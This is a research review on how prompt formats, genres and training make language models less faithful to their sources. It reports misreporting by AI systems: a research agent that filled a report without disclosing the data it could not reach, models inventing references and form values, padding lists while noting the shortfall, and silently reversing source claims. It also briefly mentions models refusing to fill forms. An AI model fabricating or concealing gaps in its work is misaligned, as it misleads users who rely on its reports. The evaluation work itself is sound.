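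Some of these changes matter more than others. One study found that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", which drops the time limit and suggests that the study had established that the drug was safe. But a summary also counted as broader if it changed "was associated" to "is associated". For the four older models, the published number of summaries that became broader equals the number that moved from past to present tense, with every prompt. The overall measure therefore seems to depend heavily on tense and doesn't show how often a model misled anyone about a treatment.

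Conventions on tense differ between fields. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals such as *Nature*, 88 already had a generalised conclusion, compared with 20 of the medical ones. With the plain request, 83 to 91 of the older models' summaries of the general science abstracts had one. For the medical abstracts, three of the four models raised the number from 20 to between 34 and 51. These models may be rewriting medical findings in the way that the rest of science reports its results. But the general science figure had little room to rise, so the contrast is only suggestive.

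Peters and Chin-Yee consider two explanations for why models overgeneralise. Scientists often overgeneralise, so a model could pick up the habit from their papers. People who rate answers may also prefer confident, widely applicable ones, and preference training on those ratings would teach a model to leave out the qualifications. To support the second explanation, Peters and Chin-Yee point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then available only as a preview, generalised less than most of the other new models. This is weak evidence, because being a preview doesn't show how much preference training a model has had.

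The Claude models complicate both explanations. Their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts, although Claude was also trained on human text and people's preferences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did go from 20% to 40% on the medical abstracts, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean there was no effect. The behavior a developer rewards may matter more than whether it uses preference training.

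Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and its effect is also evidence against simple habit as the explanation for generalised conclusions. At temperature zero, where the model picks the most likely token each time, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. If broad wording were the models' strongest habit, temperature zero should have produced more of it.

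*Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests another cause. Models rated scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople did, possibly because developers train them to treat scientific sources as reliable. A model that already treats a finding as established may barely distinguish "reduced" from "reduces".

Genre also affects what belongs in a summary. In *GUMsley*, Lin and Zeldes (2024) marked which people, places and things in 213 English texts also appeared in a human summary. The share that did ranged from 3.1% in academic writing to 11.4% in video blogs. They also tested older systems, including BRIO, a summariser trained on news. BRIO's summaries included 48% of the important items in interviews, 29% in news and only 13% in textbooks, so training on a genre evidently did not ensure good coverage of it. The BRIO figures are very rough because they come from only 24 test documents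 across 12 genres.

### Reports with sections to fill

A research agent searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,000 such reports and sorted their failures into 14 kinds. Language models proposed and merged the categories, and human experts labelled samples and refined the definitions.

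| Stage | Share of all failures | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 28.14% | Shallow analysis 11.09%, misunderstood request 10.55%, rigid planning 5.60%, narrow scope 0.90% |
| Retrieval | 33.10% | Too little outside information 16.30%, no verification 8.72%, poor integration of sources 2.91%, poor presentation of evidence 2.91%, poor use of information found 2.26% |
| Writing | 38.76% | Fabricated content 18.95%, wrong style or format 10.73%, lack of rigour 4.31%, padding 2.51%, poor structure 2.26% |

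Fabricated content, the largest category, covers invented methods, data and cases that imitate scholarly work. The percentages are shares of the failures, so they don't show how many reports contained something invented.

Kimi K2 was asked for an essay on three investors, with "authoritative empirical data support". It wrote that the family fund of one of them, Duan Yongping, had an audited annual return of 30.2% from 2003 to 2023. Zhang and colleagues think the figure was probably invented, since such details of a private investor's performance are not generally public.

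Another case comes closer to a plan that overrides the evidence. Perplexity's research agent had to review 20 years of work on chemicals that protect steel from corrosion, using statistics from publication databases. It planned 11 chapters, found that it could not access the databases, and filled the chapters anyway. It did not disclose the missing data, which was the report's most important limitation.

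An agent with nothing to report in a section may repeat real material instead of inventing findings. OpenManus, an open-source agent, had to write at least 10,000 words on AI in schools, with separate sections for methods, results and discussion. It could not carry out surveys or interviews, so it presented the same real UNESCO and OECD guidelines in all three sections.

These cases are weaker evidence of a learned convention than they seem, because the prompts required the sections. Zhang and colleagues had experts expand the 100 short questions in an existing set. One original question was how the need for closure affects whether people accept misinformation. The expanded version requires a research paper of at least 6,000 words, with methods, results and at least 30 references. An agent that cannot run a study can fully meet that request only by inventing one or by presenting other people's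 results as if they belonged there.

The short questions, which did not ask for a paper, would have been a good control for testing whether the genre leads agents to invent methods and results. Zhang and colleagues compared the two sets on citation quality, which got worse for most systems with the longer prompts, but they did not report the share of fabricated content for the short questions.

The failure counts also depend on judges that can be wrong. In a sample analysis, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged "Obsidian Bases" as an agent's invention and events in July 2025 as "future events". Obsidian Bases is a real feature of the note-taking program Obsidian, and July 2025 had already passed when the study appeared that December. Gemini had probably treated anything later than its training data as false. Human experts agreed closely with another Gemini model on the broad categories of failure, but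 that doesn't show that anyone checked whether each supposed invention was real.

Preference training could produce the same reports. Readers who compare two long answers will often prefer the one with a results section and precise figures, especially if they don't check them. Zhang and colleagues found that fabrication tended to occur alongside poor retrieval. Both explanations predict this, because an agent with little evidence has to invent more to complete the report, whether it does so out of habit or because training rewarded complete reports.

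### References that do not exist

References follow an unusually exact convention: authors, year, title, and a journal or web address. A model can get this form right without citing a real work. In 2023, a court in New York penalised a lawyer for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields and looked up 69,557 of them in three databases. The share with no confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

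Those figures are probably much too high. Naser scored each match from 0 to 100, mainly by title similarity, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. In a sample of 75 references that scored from 65 to 79, a model with web search confirmed 71 as real. With a cutoff of 65, the range falls to 9.3–23.8%, and Haiku's rate falls to 22.8%.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) gives a more drastic example of the same problem. The first version of the study reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced, but it relied on text extracted from PDFs, and damage to that text made real references look false. In November 2026, İlter replaced that version with a new check that read the references from the papers' source files. Only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were invented, 11 of them in two papers.

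Nine of the 13 entries combined parts of real references. One had the correct identifier for the well-known paper *Self-Refine*, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. One would expect such errors from a person or model that has learned what references look like but remembers only part of the one being cited. İlter's study covers published papers and cannot show which entries a model wrote. But models do make similar errors. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites research in which models got titles right most often and identifiers least often, and were more accurate about highly cited works.

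Invented references also vary between attempts. When a model gave the same reference in at least two of three attempts, Naser could confirm it 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for references that appeared only once. A stock phrase such as "thanks for watching" recurs word for word, but for references the convention determines only where they go and how they are formatted, and the model fills in different details each time.

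Naser also asked the models about the same topics without requesting references. The software found no formal citations in 3,030 answers. Naser concludes that the request causes the problem, and for ordinary questions that seems right. But readers don't expect references in an ordinary chat answer. A better test of the convention would be to ask for a literature review without mentioning references and see whether the model adds them.

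A request for references still doesn't explain why a model gives more than it can remember. One possible reason is that training rewards lists that look complete, and different training might correct this. With the looser cutoff, 9.3% of GPT-5-mini's references were unmatched, compared with 16.7% for the older GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-5-mini also listed fewer than half as many references, and the number of real ones fell from 6,519 to 3,224. Part of the improvement may therefore come from stopping sooner, which also leaves out correct content, as it did in the biographies.

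The problem persists even with web access. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web links that ten systems cited. They counted a link as hallucinated if it failed and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this standard, 3.0% to 13.3% of the links were hallucinated, though a few may have led to real pages that the archive missed.

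Rao and colleagues report that 10.7% of the links from research agents were invented, compared with 4.8% for eight models that do a simpler search. The first figure combines two agents with very different rates. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its links and supplied almost three-quarters of the research agents' total. OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler models. Long reports with many sources evidently don't have to contain a higher share of invented links. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not check this.

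They also gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify a tenth to a fifth of the links. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

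Even when a link works, the page may not support the sentence that cites it. Zhang and colleagues had a model compare statements with the pages cited for them. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had the highest citation accuracy, at 66%, while Perplexity's agent had 5%.

### Tidy endings

Many readers associate AI writing with conclusions that neatly resolve everything. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 75 by human experts and 75 by other human writers. All the human essays were written before ChatGPT was released.

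| Ending | Models | Human experts | Other human writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy resolution | 76.0% | 66.7% | 69.3% |
| Left open | 24.0% | 2.7% | 8.0% |

The difference in tidy endings is not statistically significant (p = 0.433). People usually end argumentative essays tidily too, so a tidy ending alone is poor evidence that a model writes differently from people. But with 75 essays in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

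The models left the question open much more often than people did, and the difference is significant. Bakhshi suggests that phrases such as "remains an open question" may be a learned pattern, used whether or not the evidence is divided. A simpler explanation is that the models' prompt included an instruction to engage honestly with uncertainty, which the human writers did not receive.

The two kinds of ending add up to 100% for the models, so if no essay counted as both, all 75 of their essays ended in one of these ways, compared with 52 of the experts' essays and 58 of the other writers'. The models may be more uniform in how they end essays, even though they aren't significantly more likely to tie everything up. Bakhshi did not test this difference, and a language model labelled the endings without a systematic check against human readers.

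None of these essays had a source document, so the study cannot show whether their conclusions went beyond the evidence. A researcher could test this directly by removing the limitations section and any mention of practical importance from a set of research papers, asking a model to summarize them, and counting how many summaries include a limitation or a claim of importance that the remaining text doesn't support. Running the test on the same model before and after preference training would help separate a habit learned in pretraining from the effect of rewarding summaries that sound complete.

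## Can a change of format alone make a model less faithful?

The research agents' prompts explicitly asked for sections on methods and results. A prompt can also suggest a genre without naming it. Speakers' names followed by colons look like a transcript, and the headings "Findings" and "Impression" look like a radiology report. In pretraining, a model learns how texts with each layout usually continue, so changing the layout, punctuation or sentence pattern could lead it to follow different conventions even when the content stays the same.

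In the equation that separates the prior from the input, format is part of t, the text so far. Changing the format changes the prior, p(y | t), and may also change how strongly the input x affects the next word. The output could therefore become less faithful even though x stays the same.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether a model can learn to treat a sentence's pattern of parts of speech as a sign of its topic. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same pattern but no meaning, and in the paper's opening example a model answers "France" to both.

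Shaib and colleagues built training data in which each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. The facts came from a Wikipedia-based collection that links pairs of names, such as Catalonia and Spain, and labels the relation between them, such as country, occupation or genre. Every pattern stated only that the two names were related, because more specific wording, such as "is located in", would have revealed that the answer was a place. The researchers wrote two sentences for each pattern by hand, used Claude Sonnet to produce the rest and checked the results.

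They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, on 21,606 examples. They then gave each model a sentence with its second name missing and counted how often the model supplied the right name. The table shows the five versions of the sentence, with examples from the country pattern.

| Version | Wording after the first name | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
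| As in training | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| Antonyms | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Nonsense | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Paraphrase | (a new sentence, "a fundamental association exists between" the two) | 53% | 75% | 84% |

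The first four versions share a pattern, which the paraphrase changes while keeping the original meaning. The smallest model did much better with antonyms in a familiar pattern (90%) than with the original meaning in a new one (53%). This is the study's best evidence that form can matter more than meaning. The gap narrowed to 9 points in the largest model, so larger models seem to depend less on the familiar pattern.

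However, the antonyms are a weak test of meaning. To "lack a detachment" is, if anything, to be connected, so the sentence still relates the two names. The nonsense sentences are also a problem for the explanation. They have the familiar pattern, so by Shaib and colleagues' own criteria a model that relies on it should do well on them, but accuracy was only 13 to 24%. The models may have relied partly on small words instead, since the antonym version keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" from the training sentence and the nonsense version keeps only "to".

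Shaib and colleagues also tested each fact in a pattern that belonged to a different relation. With the training wording, accuracy fell to 42%, 51% and 40% for the three model sizes. In one example, the 7-billion-parameter model completed a sentence about Catalonia with "Spain" when the sentence had the country pattern, but with "province" when it had the pattern for "instance of", the relation that gives the kind of thing something is.

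"Province" is a reasonable answer, though they count it as an error. The sentences indicated only that two things were related, so the pattern was the main clue to which relation the question was about. A model that had learned the training data perfectly might also write "province". The drop shows that a model can use a sentence pattern as an instruction, but these sentences had little meaning for the pattern to override. A harder test would put a clear question, such as one about the capital of Ontario, into the pattern that the model had learned for genres.

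The models also had no document or image to work from in this experiment. They recalled facts from training, so a wrong answer was not unfaithful to an input.

In a second experiment, the models did receive an input, a tweet to label as positive, negative or neutral. The task comes from FlanV2, a fine-tuning collection that presents each task in a fixed set of templates. Shaib and colleagues rewrote the templates with synonyms and compared those that fitted the tweet's "domain" with those that did not. OLMo-2-7B labelled 85% of tweets correctly with the templates that fitted and 48% with the others. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 36%.

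Part of this gap comes from how Shaib and colleagues sorted the templates. They put a template in the first group if the model had already labelled that tweet correctly with it, and in the second if it had not. A question that failed once will probably fail again after a few words are replaced with synonyms, whether or not its syntax caused the failure. They also say they could not confirm whether GPT-4o was trained on FlanV2.

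In one example, GPT-4o-mini was given a tweet about a film night and had to choose a label that did *not* fit the tweet's attitude. It answered "positive", the label that did fit, so it had answered the usual question instead of the one in the prompt. But a person might also take such an odd "not" for a typing error.

### Equivalent layouts, different scores

Concern about format goes back at least to *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). The study changed prompt details that carry no meaning, which *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) lists as separators, capital letters and spacing. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. The problem persisted with larger models, more examples in the prompt and instruction tuning.

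The usual effect is much smaller than the maximum. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5's scores differed between formats by a median of 6.4 points across 53 tasks, but by up to 56 points on one task. Sclar and colleagues also found that formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so the poor formats were not simply harder to read.

*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the character that separated the examples in a prompt. It tested 30 characters on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 16.1 for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B.

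GPT-4o had the widest gap, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". But its average over all 30 characters was 69.3%, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. So most of the other characters affected GPT-4o much less than the gap suggests.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of several kinds of change on later models, using six sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows the average drop, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each kind. "Padding" means adding characters such as spaces, quotation marks or newlines at the beginning and end of the prompt.

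| Model | Padding | Typing errors and changes within words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.8 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 9.4 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that leading commercial models are about as sensitive as smaller open ones. That holds for typing errors, but padding barely affected the two commercial models. Padding is the better test of format because, unlike a typing error, an extra blank line can't make a question harder to understand.

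Format still has some effect on how well models answer questions about images. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested 48 prompt formats, and the scores of GPT-5.2-mini and GPT-5.2-nano each varied by 4.2 points. Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to format, since the larger version of Qwen2.5-VL varied less than the smaller one but the larger Gemma 3 varied more.

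### When a lower score means less grounding

Suppose a notice says that a shop closes at 6 pm, and a model has to report the closing time. A program that looks for "6 pm" will mark both "18:00" and "5 pm" wrong, but the notice supports "18:00", so only "5 pm" shows a loss of grounding.

In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that rigid scoring explains much of the reported sensitivity to prompt format. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when scoring compared the probabilities of the answer options and ignored what the model would have written. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

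Individual answers can change even when the average stays steady. Human annotators checked the answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others.

Romanou and colleagues separate the two effects. They score each answer as 1 or 0 and divide the variance:

total variance = variance between questions' average scores + average variance within a question

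Suppose a model answers question A correctly only in the first format and question B only in the second. It scores 50% in each format, so the averages show no effect of format. But each question also has an average score of 0.5, so the variance between questions is zero and all of the variance is within questions. In experiments by Romanou and colleagues, variance within questions reached about half of the total for some models. This share is an upper limit on the effect of format, because they ran each prompt only once and some answers might have changed even if the format had stayed the same.

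One of Su and colleagues' tests comes closer to measuring grounding because the prompt contains the answer. The prompt lists keys with their values, and the model has to return the value for one key. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the character between the entries. The relevant key received 25% more weight when that character was a newline instead of a space, as measured by a method that removes parts of the prompt and records how the output changes.

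So a delimiter can affect how well a model uses its input. But we can't tell from a score of 0% whether the model copied the wrong value, invented one or wrote the right one in an unexpected form. The effect doesn't require a discourse convention either, since a space may make it unclear where one entry ends. Su and colleagues found that naming the separator in the prompt often helped, raising Llama 3.1 8B's average on another set of questions from 29.9% to 57.8%. The newline was one of the best separators. Inserted paragraph breaks made image descriptions less accurate, though, so the newline's effect must depend on the task.

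### Forms that leave no room for "unknown"

Companies often have models fill in forms instead of writing prose. A form specifies the fields and sometimes lists the permitted values for each. If it requires a value that the input doesn't contain, the model has to break the form's rules or invent one.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 models invented social media posts that showed the number of likes and replies but not the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people had reacted. The table shows how often they described a reaction they could not have seen.

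| Model | Prose | Form that allows "insufficient evidence" | Form that requires an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The change of format clearly altered GPT-5.5's result, since the post and the question stayed the same. Most of the open models already invented reactions in prose, which left little room for the form to increase the rate. Haiku scored 0% because it refused to fill in the form at all, as Opus also did in 39 of 53 attempts. Some of the answers counted as inventions are also less clearly invented than others. A post's 12,400 likes give some reason to call the reaction "positive", but no basis for listing the themes of replies that nobody can see.

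Usman also used customer support tickets for calls that had no transcript. In all 20 trials, GPT-5.5 chose a mood for the customer from a fixed list. In the free-text field for a quotation, it wrote every time that no quotation was available. The model could evidently detect that the evidence was missing, but the list of moods had no option for reporting this.

An option such as "not stated" helps only if the model uses it. Usman tested five open models with software that blocked any token that did not fit the form but allowed the answer "insufficient evidence". In about 200 trials, the models gave that answer 12 times for how controversial the post was and never for the general mood, the themes or the quotation.

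Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, tested lists with a minimum length, using 558 real documents and a preregistered analysis plan. One email contained a single request, but the form asked for at least three requests. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, then added an ordinary sentence from the email and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

The table shows results for eight open models on documents that had fewer items than the minimum of three or five.

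| Form | Lists with too many entries |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% |
| Minimum stated | 55.4% |
| Minimum stated, with a note to list all available items if there are fewer | 31.0% |
| Minimum enforced by software | 90.1% |
| Minimum enforced, but "N/A" allowed | 51.0% |

When a document had enough items, the stated minimum did not make the lists longer, so the models added entries because they had places to fill, not because a number in the form made them write more in general. However, the models left out 24.3% of real items with the note about shorter lists, compared with 17.0% without a minimum.

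When a minimum number of entries was stated, about 63% of the extra entries were real text from the source but of the wrong kind, and about 30% were invented. For example, "Thanks, Alan" appears in the email, but nothing there supports calling it a request. Checking only whether each entry appears in the source would miss this error, and nearly half of the extra entries passed such a check.

The padding looks more like an attempt to meet a required minimum than a learned discourse convention. The prompt called for all the requests, while the form required at least three, and the models could not satisfy both truthfully. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, the share of lists with too many entries rose from under 50% to over 80%. The model often noted in its reasoning that there were too few items, so the padding was not an oversight.

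Only 0.3% of the forms in a large collection of real ones require two or more entries. A minimum of one is more common and can still lead models to list items that aren't in the document. On documents with no relevant items, the models listed something 34.9% of the time without a minimum and 82.4% of the time when software enforced a minimum of one. Allowing "N/A" reduced the higher rate to 30.0%, so the option worked much better here than when the form required several entries.

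Benchmarks differ on what a model should do with a missing value. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025) instructs models to fill a required field with a placeholder if its value is missing, or with the first option if the field has a fixed list. A model that follows this rule might record an unpaid bill as "paid" because "paid" is listed first. *ExtractBench* (2026), published in February, counts a value given for an empty field as a hallucination and separates this error from a missed value. An unrelated benchmark published in July, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), gives credit for correctly leaving a field empty. Training a model to do well on one of these benchmarks may teach it to do the opposite of what another requires.

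### Demanding prompts and unreadable images

In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked three open vision-language models about 600 artificial images in which the requested detail, such as the name on a badge, was missing or illegible. They paired each image with five increasingly forceful prompts. The mildest asked whether the name was clearly visible, yes or no. The second asked the model to try to transcribe it, and the strongest demanded a transcription "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

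All three models invented details much more often at the second level than at the first. The change of task may explain the increase, because "No" fully answers the first prompt while the second asks for a name. The rate did not rise steadily after that, falling at the third level for Qwen3-VL-8B, the fourth for Qwen2-VL-7B, and the fifth for MiniCPM-V 2.6.

Hong and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models refuse hostile requests but leaves them vulnerable to rigid formats. The badge and clock prompts printed in their paper do not test the claim about formats, because they differ in tone and in how strongly they oblige the model to answer, not in layout. A refusal also does not always show better grounding. In one response to the strongest prompt, the model declined to give the name on a badge for privacy reasons, which implies that there was a name to read.

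Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 800 images in a larger follow-up, *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. DeepSeek-VL-7B's hallucination rate rose from 38.6% with the mildest prompt to 63.8% with the strongest, while InternVL2.5-8B's stayed at about 14%. Gemma-4-E4B's rate peaked at 13.5% with a prompt of intermediate strength and fell to 0.1% with the strongest.

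The exact figures may be unreliable. The average given for Gemma-4-E4B is 2.05%, but three of its five published rates alone imply an average of at least 3%. Some of the stronger prompts also told the model to answer "present" unless it was certain that an object was absent. The scoring counted such answers as hallucinations, even though the model was following the instruction.

### Sorting the evidence

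The table separates the experiments that measured only a change in score from those that checked the output against an input.

| Experiment | What changed | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | Separators, capitals, spacing | Score |
| Su and colleagues, MMLU | One separating character | Score |
| Romanou and colleagues | Padding, typing errors, wording | Score |
| Hua and colleagues | Prompt template | Score, with two ways of marking |
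| Shaib and colleagues, pairs of names | Sentence pattern and meaning | Score on facts from training |
| Shaib and colleagues, tweets | Template wording | Score on labels for a supplied text |
| Su and colleagues, dictionary | One separating character | Score, with the answer in the prompt |
| Usman | Prose or form | Unsupported output |
| Barali and Paudel | Minimum length of a list | Unsupported output |
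| Hong and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues | Force of the request | Unsupported output |

The experiments that counted unsupported output changed what the model was allowed or told to write, while those that changed only harmless details of layout counted right and wrong answers. To combine the two approaches, a researcher could present the same facts as plain notes, as a memo and as a news story, request the same summary each time, and count the statements that the facts don't support. If the news layout produced more invented quotations, for example, the layout would have triggered a habit of the genre even though the requested summary didn't require quotations.

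## How can the pull of a convention be told apart from other causes, and reduced?

Suppose a report says a drug failed its trial, but a model's summary says the drug worked. The model may have followed a convention of news stories, which tend to announce successes. But it could also have made the same error because its training text described the drug as effective, because later training taught it to correct claims that look wrong, or because it misread the report. The remedy depends on the cause, since weakening the convention won't help if the model misread the report.

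### The same form with a different claim

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, built 940 pairs of documents to study models that change what a source claims. Both documents in a pair use the same template, styled as an official report, and present their claim as the conclusion of a large study. One claim fits what the model has learned, and the other is the opposite. The model must summarise the document, so a faithful summary repeats the claim in either case. The model may add a separate note that it disagrees.

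The measure is a difference between two shares:

faithfulness gap = share of faithful summaries when the claim fits − share when it conflicts

They tested 22 checkpoints (saved versions of models, some from different stages of training). Every checkpoint summarised the fitting documents faithfully more often than the conflicting ones, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with faithful summaries of about 99% of the fitting documents and 66.7% of the conflicting ones. The form alone cannot explain these gaps, because it is the same in both versions.

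The kind of claim helps separate the other causes. The next table gives the average gap, in percentage points, for 19 open checkpoints in two variants of the task. In one, the model wrote a one-sentence answer to a question about the document. In the other, it chose one of three labels for whether the document supported a statement.

| Kind of claim | One-sentence answer | Choice of label |
|---|---|---|
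| Safety-related, such as health misinformation | 30.6 | 33.0 |
| Facts and mathematics | 9.5 | 13.2 |
| Open questions, such as political ones | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The gap almost disappears for open questions, where the model has no firm answer. Claims about ordinary facts and mathematics raise no safety concerns, so their gap probably comes from stored knowledge. The gap is much larger for safety-related claims, which suggests that training to avoid harmful content adds to the effect.

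The gap also grew most during preference training. For Tulu 3 70B, an open model, it rose from 4.2 points after fine-tuning on examples to 31.2 after DPO. On safety-related claims, the share of summaries that reversed the claim with no note of the change rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Zahraei and colleagues also trained their own models with and without safety data. Leaving it out made summaries of safety-related claims more faithful, by 7.5 points after DPO, but made summaries of facts and mathematics slightly less faithful. They caution that the cause may be the preference data and not DPO itself, since training on the same data with another method might have the same effect.

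Refusals count as unfaithful summaries in this study, but they wouldn't mislead readers, who can see them. Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of the conflicting safety-related documents and silently reversed only 1.3%.

Model size may also help distinguish the causes. The gap was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 for the 70B version. In the experiment by Shaib and colleagues, larger models depended less on a familiar sentence pattern. The models and tasks were different, but a fault that grows with size seems more likely to come from stored knowledge or later training than from simple reliance on form.

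Form cannot create the gap by itself, but it may affect how a model handles a claim it would reject. Zahraei and colleagues also had seven models summarise 328 real posts containing health misinformation. Silent reversals fell to two in 4,592 responses, and most of the unfaithful summaries softened the claim instead. The researchers attribute this to the posts' informal style, which is less forceful than an official report's. But the posts also made different claims, so the comparison does not isolate style.

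### Checking whether the model perceived the evidence

Before blaming a prior for an error, a researcher should check that the model could perceive the evidence against the prior. Fang and colleagues did this with questions such as whether soccer was being played in the picture, where the right answer was always yes. Qwen2.5-VL 7B answered 64.1% of these questions correctly in cases where it had kept its wrong guess from the text, and 78.2% in cases where the image had led it to correct the guess. Poor recognition therefore probably caused some of the errors that seem to come from a prior.

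Ren and colleagues tried to rule out perception as the cause of LLaVA-1.5-7B's errors. They tested its vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers for the language model, on yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs. LLaVA had answered all of these questions wrongly, but the encoder alone answered 83.0% of them correctly. They conclude that the encoder detects the objects and that the language model's priors cause most of the errors.

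Their other figures undermine this conclusion. When the encoder indicated that an object was present, it was right 83.7% of the time, and it found 98.3% of the present objects. Together with the overall accuracy, these figures imply that the object was present in about 82% of the questions, so a program that always answered "present" would have scored almost as well as the encoder. They also imply that the encoder wrongly detected about 85% of the absent objects. Most of LLaVA's errors in this test were overlooked objects, and when it invented an object, the encoder usually made the same mistake.

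A fair check therefore needs plenty of questions with each answer, and separate scores for objects that are present and absent.

### The same content with a different form

To measure the effect of a convention, a researcher has to reverse the design of Zahraei and colleagues by keeping the content the same and changing the form. The researcher must also vary whether the input supports the statement that the form encourages, because that statement may be correct. Varying both gives a two-by-two test.

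Suppose a model summarises notes on a patient's chest X-ray. In half of the trials, the notes have the layout and headings of a radiology report (the cue). In the other half, the same facts appear as plain notes. Half of the notes in each group also include an earlier measurement showing that the heart was the same size (the evidence). The instruction is always to summarise the notes and never mentions a comparison. The researcher counts how many summaries say that the heart is unchanged.

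The numbers below are invented and show the pattern that each cause would produce by itself.

| Cause | Cue and evidence | Cue, no evidence | Evidence, no cue | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | 95% | 40% | 90% | 5% |
| Stored knowledge | 90% | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| Length | 95% | 36% | 90% | 20% |
| Failure to perceive the evidence | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If a convention is responsible, the unsupported claim might appear in 40% of the summaries with the cue and 5% of those without it. With 200 summaries in each group, the margin of error on this 35-point difference would be about ±7 points. The groups with evidence are there to check that the model can make the comparison when the evidence supports it.

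Stored knowledge would also produce many unsupported claims. For example, the model may have learned that most hearts stay the same size between scans. But if stored knowledge were the cause, the layout would not affect these claims.

The effect of length is harder to distinguish from that of a convention. Suppose a report layout leads to summaries of 100 words instead of 50, and every 50 words have a 20% chance of including an unsupported comparison. The chance then rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% because of length alone, but the layout's convention appears to be the cause. To test this, another group of summaries could use a layout that produces the same length but doesn't call for comparisons, such as a letter to a friend. If the rate in that group is also 36%, length is enough to explain the result. Greater length should also increase other unsupported claims, whereas the convention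 should mainly increase comparisons.

If the model fails to perceive the evidence, adding the earlier measurement changes little. Training that makes models correct their sources should not matter here, because nothing in the notes looks false or harmful.

Real results would probably mix these patterns. If the claim appeared in 60% of the summaries with the layout cue alone and 25% with neither, the cue would account for 35 percentage points, and something else would explain the remaining 25. The researcher could also add notes in which the earlier measurement shows a smaller heart. "Unchanged" would then contradict the input, so these notes would test whether the convention can override evidence as well as fill a gap.

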